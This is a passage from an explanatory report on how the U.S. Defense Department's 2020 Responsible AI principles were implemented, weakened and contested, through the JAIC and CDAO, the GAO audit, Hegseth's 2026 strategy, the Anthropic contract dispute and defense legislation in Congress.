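Harper's *U.S. Military Wants to Bring Allies into AI Fold* reports that Patel considered the meeting a success. Three more countries had joined by the time Britain hosted the fourth meeting, the first outside the United States, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum*. The partnership is the best documented of the JAIC's ethics projects, since journalists and a foreign government reported on it too. It was also the furthest from any actual AI system, since agreeing on principles with allies such as Norway could not ensure that the United States tested its models properly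 before fielding them.

### Promises and results

Above all, the rest of the Department needed the JAIC to provide a guide to applying the principles. In early autumn 2020, the JAIC expected to get a detailed guide to employees across the Pentagon within six months, covering everything from office software to lethal weapons, FedScoop reported. In January 2021, before the six months were up, Patel was still "working towards" it. She told Nextgov that it would be "premature" to discuss details of the policy and that her main focus was on raising awareness.

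The Department's overarching guidance, an implementation pathway, came out in June 2022, more than a year late. Patel went slowly because, as she said in the JAIC's review, "understanding has to occur across the Department before we can put out policy." The JAIC relied on persuasion, so it could hardly skip that step. Meanwhile, program managers elsewhere in the Pentagon had five broad sentences and little official help interpreting them. Breaking Defense called implementation "still nascent" in September 2020, and Lamberth used the same word for Responsible AI in March 2022, in RSIS's *Putting Principles into Practice*.

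The Defense Innovation Board had also addressed four of its twelve recommendations to the JAIC. One asked it to advise the Secretary on how to announce the principles and write them into lasting policy. Beyond that, the Board wanted the office to:

- sort the Department's uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risks (recommendation 9);
- assess how well the Department was implementing the principles (recommendation 10);
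- hold an annual conference on AI safety, security and robustness, with outside voices (recommendation 12).

The risk taxonomy would have helped the Pentagon adopt mature, low-risk systems quickly and save its closest scrutiny for the rest. The JAIC made a start on it. Its testers spoke of "ethically classifying operational regimes", which seems to mean grouping the situations in which a system might operate by the ethical problems they raise. Its harms analysis and risk assessment would also have helped with this. But there is no sign that it finished a taxonomy for the whole Department. RAND produced a similar taxonomy that divided military AI into office, mission-support and operational uses, partly by the consequences of failure but not by legal or ethical risk.

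The JAIC's January 2021 review lists activities but doesn't say whether any AI project met the principles. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Hicks made assessment an explicit duty in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible AI at the U.S. Dept of Defense* (2021), directing the JAIC's director to "develop, assess, and report on" implementation. This left the JAIC in the awkward position of assessing work it was coordinating. No public assessment seems to have followed before the office closed.

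The conference on AI ethics and safety that the Board had asked for came closest to happening. The Department held AI symposiums in September 2020 and in 2021, but both were general events on military AI. Esper announced the partnership at the first, according to The Sociable, and the JAIC asked outside experts for ideas on Responsible AI at the second.

### Whether ethics slows the military down

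Patel said that ethics was "not meant to be an obstacle or slow things down", answering the concern that American forces might lose time testing and documenting their military AI if China and Russia put fewer limits on theirs. She argued that many of the principles were sound engineering practice, and the JAIC wanted to fit its tools into developers' existing routines so that they would be easier to adopt. Merel Ekelhof, a foreign exchange officer at the CDAO, later went further in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, arguing that the principles could speed up adoption because people are quicker to use systems they have reason to trust.

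The reply is convincing for a model card, which takes little time to write and may keep another team from misusing the model. It is less convincing when a model fails a test, because the model then has to wait, and the principles would be pointless if it didn't. Pinelis was more candid about this in August 2020, when she was asked, in effect, to look beyond AI that makes tedious work more efficient. She said that "we're not going to be moving in that direction" until the Pentagon could test whether its systems adhered to the principles. The delay was deliberate, although the JAIC had no authority to impose it on anyone else.

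### The move into the CDAO

Patel left in October 2021, after about 20 months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*. Within weeks the Pentagon announced that it would put the JAIC, the department's chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists, under a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The CDAO began work in February 2022, and the JAIC stopped operating independently on 1 June. *Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS, as offices cease to exist* (Gill, 2022) reported that officials expected the JAIC's staff to stay but spread out across the new office.

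The ethics work continued after the move to the CDAO under Diane Staheli, who had led research groups at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and became chief of Responsible AI shortly before the JAIC closed. DefenseScoop reported a gap of nearly nine months after Patel's departure. The job passed from a lawyer to an engineer with degrees in software engineering and human factors, the study of how people interact with technology. It also moved from the JAIC's policy team to the CDAO's directorate for AI assurance, which brought it closer to the kind of measurement Pinelis had called for.

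In the CDAO's interview *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, Staheli said that she was expanding the team and working with a council of Responsible AI specialists from across the Department. She also planned a set of tools for developers, program managers and senior leaders. Her first step was to find out which tools they needed, which suggests that the JAIC's model card and risk assessments were not yet a toolkit that the whole Department could use.

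## How far the principles bind the Department

The Defense Innovation Board's first of twelve recommendations was that the JAIC propose "policy issuances to ensure the lasting nature" of the principles. Esper's memorandum was a policy issuance, but of a type that does not last very long.

How strongly a Pentagon rule binds depends on its form. A memorandum from the Secretary is an order to everyone below, but a successor can withdraw it with another memorandum. A directive is part of the Department's rulebook, assigns duties to particular officials, and stays in effect until someone formally revises or cancels it. A contract term binds a company, which can lose money or the contract for breaking it. A statute binds the Secretary too, and only Congress can change it.

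The principles get their authority from a February 2020 memorandum, which nobody seems to have rescinded. Since 2023 they have also had the force of a directive, but only for AI in weapons. The Pentagon began including them in its invitations to bidders in 2020. No statute clearly names them, although a defense act from December 2025 comes close.

### The ethics-washing objection

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told reporters in February 2020 that she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". Ethics-washing means using ethical language to make an activity look respectable while changing little in practice. She added that the word "appropriate" was "open to a lot of interpretations", PBS reported.

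The objection is that the principles are so broad that almost any conduct can pass as compliance, and that nobody outside the Department can enforce them. Because the Department both interprets and polices its own promise, the principles are a weak restraint and may serve mainly to reassure engineers, allies and the public.

The charge of vagueness fits some principles better than others. One requires personnel to exercise "appropriate" levels of judgment, and an officer accused of using too little can always answer that the level was appropriate. But the principle on reliability requires "explicit, well-defined uses", and an inspector could quickly check whether a program office had written any down.

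Shanahan replied that narrower rules would go out of date. "Tech adapts. Tech evolves," he said. Later events partly support him. Chatbots built on large language models became popular less than three years later, and by 2026 the Pentagon was offering such models to its three million personnel. A rule written in 2020 for image recognition would not have covered these models, but the five principles do so without amendment.

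Shanahan's reply answers the complaint about wording but not the one about enforcement. Broad rules work in law largely because someone other than the people they bind interprets them. "Reasonable care" is about as vague as "appropriate care", but courts have defined it over many cases. No court does this for the principles. A soldier, or the family of someone killed in a strike, would have little hope of suing the Pentagon for breaking a policy memorandum. Congress can hold hearings and its auditors can publish findings, but the auditors can't order a program office to comply.

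The Board had suggested a partial remedy. Its second recommendation was a senior committee, reporting to the deputy secretary, that would make sure the Department's AI projects were consistent with the principles. The Pentagon would still have been reviewing its own projects, but the committee's members would have outranked the program managers.

Shanahan also described the principles as confidence-building measures, diplomats' term for steps that reduce suspicion between rivals, such as giving notice of a military exercise or inviting foreign observers. These measures work best when the other side can check them, and nobody in Beijing or at Google can check whether an American targeting model has a well-defined use. By making reassurance one of the principles' purposes, Shanahan also concedes a good deal to Suchman. Whether the principles do more than reassure remains in dispute, and the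 answer depends on what the Department did next.

### The principles in contracts

The adopted text makes only "DoD personnel" responsible, but private companies build much of the Pentagon's AI. If a contract doesn't require the vendor to hand over records of its training data, the Department's staff may be unable to make the system traceable.

In February 2020 the Pentagon planned to refer to the principles in contracts in language that it could not enforce. By May the Department had begun inserting them into requests for proposals, the documents that invite companies to bid, Mulchandani said, according to MeriTalk. This showed bidders what the Department cared about, but a company that promises a model card in its bid has to deliver one only if the signed contract includes that promise.

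The JAIC followed with a procurement pilot in July 2021. By then Deputy Secretary Hicks had ordered recommendations, due that September, on how to build Responsible AI into the requirements for buying AI and existing checks on suppliers. Almost a year and a half after Esper's decision, the Department was still working out what to ask of companies.

### From memorandum to directive

Hicks, who served under President Biden, could have let the principles fade with the administration that adopted them. In her Department of Defense memorandum of 26 May 2021 she instead repeated all five and applied them to AI "of any scale", for warfighting and business alike. She also set out six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice:

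- **Governance:** oversight and clear guidelines, both in each part of the Department and across the whole.
- **Warfighter trust:** training, testing, real-time monitoring and feedback from users.
- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** tools and policies for managing risk from development onward.
- **Requirements validation:** Responsible AI in the official requirements for AI systems.
- **Ecosystem:** cooperation with universities, industry and allies.
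- **Workforce:** recruiting and training people who understand Responsible AI.

Requirements validation was potentially the strongest way to enforce the principles. Before the military buys a major system, officials write down what it has to do, and a council of senior officers approves the most important requirements. If those requirements included, for example, a way to shut down a drone that behaves unexpectedly, a drone without one would fail to meet them, just as it would if it couldn't fly far enough.

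Hicks created a Responsible AI Working Council to plan this work, with members from the armed services, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, the general counsel's office and about a dozen other offices. The JAIC was to train them with material from its Champions pilot. The members held the rank of colonel or its equivalent, so the council was more junior than the committee the Board had wanted. Hicks asked it for plans and recommendations but gave it no power to stop a project.

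The council's main product was the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. Hicks wanted the final version within 150 days, by late October 2021, but the council finished it in June 2022. GAO counts 64 lines of effort in the Pathway, sorted by tenet and assigned to particular offices. The CDAO would provide guidance, while the services and agencies would do most of the work and find their own staff and money for it. An office that has to pay for a task from its own budget can easily postpone it. One of the first tasks they completed, a sensible start, was to designate or hire people to lead on Responsible AI.

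The January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 did more to carry out the Board's first recommendation. It requires that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with the principles and the Pathway. The directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, so the principles are now part of an existing approval process.

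The principles gained no further force outside weapons policy. A program that screens officers for promotion, for example, remained under the memoranda alone, although the Board had expected the "equitable" principle to matter most in that kind of work. The weapons requirement may not last either, because President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 to update the directive gave officials an opportunity to remove it.

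### Hegseth's definition of Responsible AI

Pete Hegseth, Secretary since January 2025, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The unclassified memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) published under its new name, does not rescind or mention the five principles, but it has a passage on Responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

In that passage Hegseth rejected models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, which would become a primary criterion for buying models. The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

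In a speech three days later, he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" and within the laws that govern the Department, as quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon releases artificial intelligence strategy* (2026). This is close to the Pentagon's position before 2020, when it was bound by law but had no principles specific to AI. Operators may still be unable to understand or turn off a lawful and truthful model.

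Hegseth's memorandum lists "blockers" to eliminate, including data sharing, security authorizations, testing, contracting and hiring. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among them, but the memorandum puts Responsible AI under a separate heading. Still, the "reliable" principle depends on testing, which is on the list. Hegseth also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for each intended use. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it.

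Two of his less prominent orders matter more for the status of the principles. He told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance, presumably including Hicks's memorandum and the Pathway, into line with his own memorandum. He also had the under secretary for research and engineering set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute, which appear to include the principles.

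The same under secretary has overseen the CDAO, including its Responsible AI staff, since August 2025. Before that, the office reported directly to the deputy secretary. There is no public sign that the Barrier Removal Board has waived any of the principles, but a program manager who wanted an exemption could now ask the board for one.

The older meaning of Responsible AI is still in use alongside Hegseth's. In its report of 14 October 2026, GAO still defined Responsible AI as the approach that implements the five principles, and traced it to the memoranda of 2020 and 2021. It also treated Hegseth's strategy as a clarification of the same concept. The two meanings are compatible in principle, since a model can be objective, free of vendor restrictions and well tested, but they conflict when testing takes time.

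### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

An "any lawful use" clause prevents a company from limiting what the Pentagon does with its product. Such limits were central to the 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, Anthropic wanted to prohibit certain lawful uses. The Department responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk" and directing agencies to stop using its technology within six months.

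The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, backed the Department's decision to remove Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

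It is unclear whether either side invoked the 2020 principles. They would have helped Anthropic little, because they are the Department's promises about its own conduct, give suppliers no right to set limits, and don't forbid any category of use. The dispute is evidence against Shanahan's hope that the principles would build the industry's confidence, since at least one leading AI company apparently wanted firmer guarantees than the Pentagon's own policies provided.

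The Pentagon has meanwhile shown that it can write principles into contracts. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, its head of contracting policy, issued templates for enforcing the White House's "Unbiased AI Principles", which require large language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the templates include wording for both solicitations and final contracts. Buyers can adapt the wording, but Tenaglia called compliance with the White House's rules mandatory. Buyers must also get enough information from the contractor to judge whether a model complies. Some of that information might also help with traceability, though that isn't its purpose.

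### What auditors found

GAO's October report is a rare examination of whether individual projects follow the Department's policy. The auditors surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, for purposes such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow Hicks's six tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

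Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole Department, which reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Some of the ten were also at an early stage. Still, four exceptions in ten is a lot, given that Hicks had ordered five years earlier that Responsible AI go into all applicable requirements.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the principles came in "a memo" and were not a formal instruction. She said people building AI at the Pentagon understood that the principles were important, even though they weren't rules.

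The gaps probably stem from a shortage of expertise as well as a lack of legal force. Officials told GAO that more access to expertise would help them, but the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had little to spare. In 2023 the division got permission to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. GAO recommended that the CDAO address its staffing needs and define the duties and meeting schedule of the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

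These findings partly support Suchman. The Department left seven of ten posts empty, as it might well have done if it meant the principles only as decoration. But in that case it probably would not have put them into its weapons directive. GAO could also measure the projects against the written commitments, which is a modest form of outside enforcement.

Outside scrutiny has since become harder. In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, the new name doesn't change existing AI regulations, but the office's website now lists only its chief and principal deputy. The public can no longer use the site to find out who is in charge of Responsible AI.

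### Congress

If the principles were written into statute, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. Congress has legislated on military AI ethics before, but only in general terms. For example, the annual defense bill of December 2023 set up a council to govern "responsible, coordinated and ethical" use of AI at the Pentagon, according to Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023). Creating a council doesn't require any project to follow a particular principle.

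Section 1533 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 goes further by requiring the Secretary to set up a team to write a Department-wide framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include "compliance with ethical principles regarding the use of artificial intelligence models", according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists June 2027 as the deadline for the framework.

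The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* takes this to mean the Department's ethical AI principles. That is the natural reading, but the clause doesn't specify a set of principles. A Secretary who replaced the five principles with objectivity and lawful use could argue that the framework should test for those instead. Lawfare, a national security law site, observes that this cautious provision arguably diverges from the more risk-tolerant strategy of January 2026.

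Senator Adam Schiff tried to close that loophole for weapons on 8 June 2026 with a Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. It would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the five principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", before Hegseth took office. The Pentagon would have to keep the principles public and publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect. The bill would write what the 2023 directive already required into law and make it harder to change quietly. A separate bill from Coons and Reed would put similar requirements into Title 10 without relying on the Department's text.

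Schiff's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. A narrower measure, which Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defense bill, has advanced further. It is meant to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). It overlaps with the "responsible" principle but would leave the other four largely untouched. By mid-October the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but the full Senate had not.
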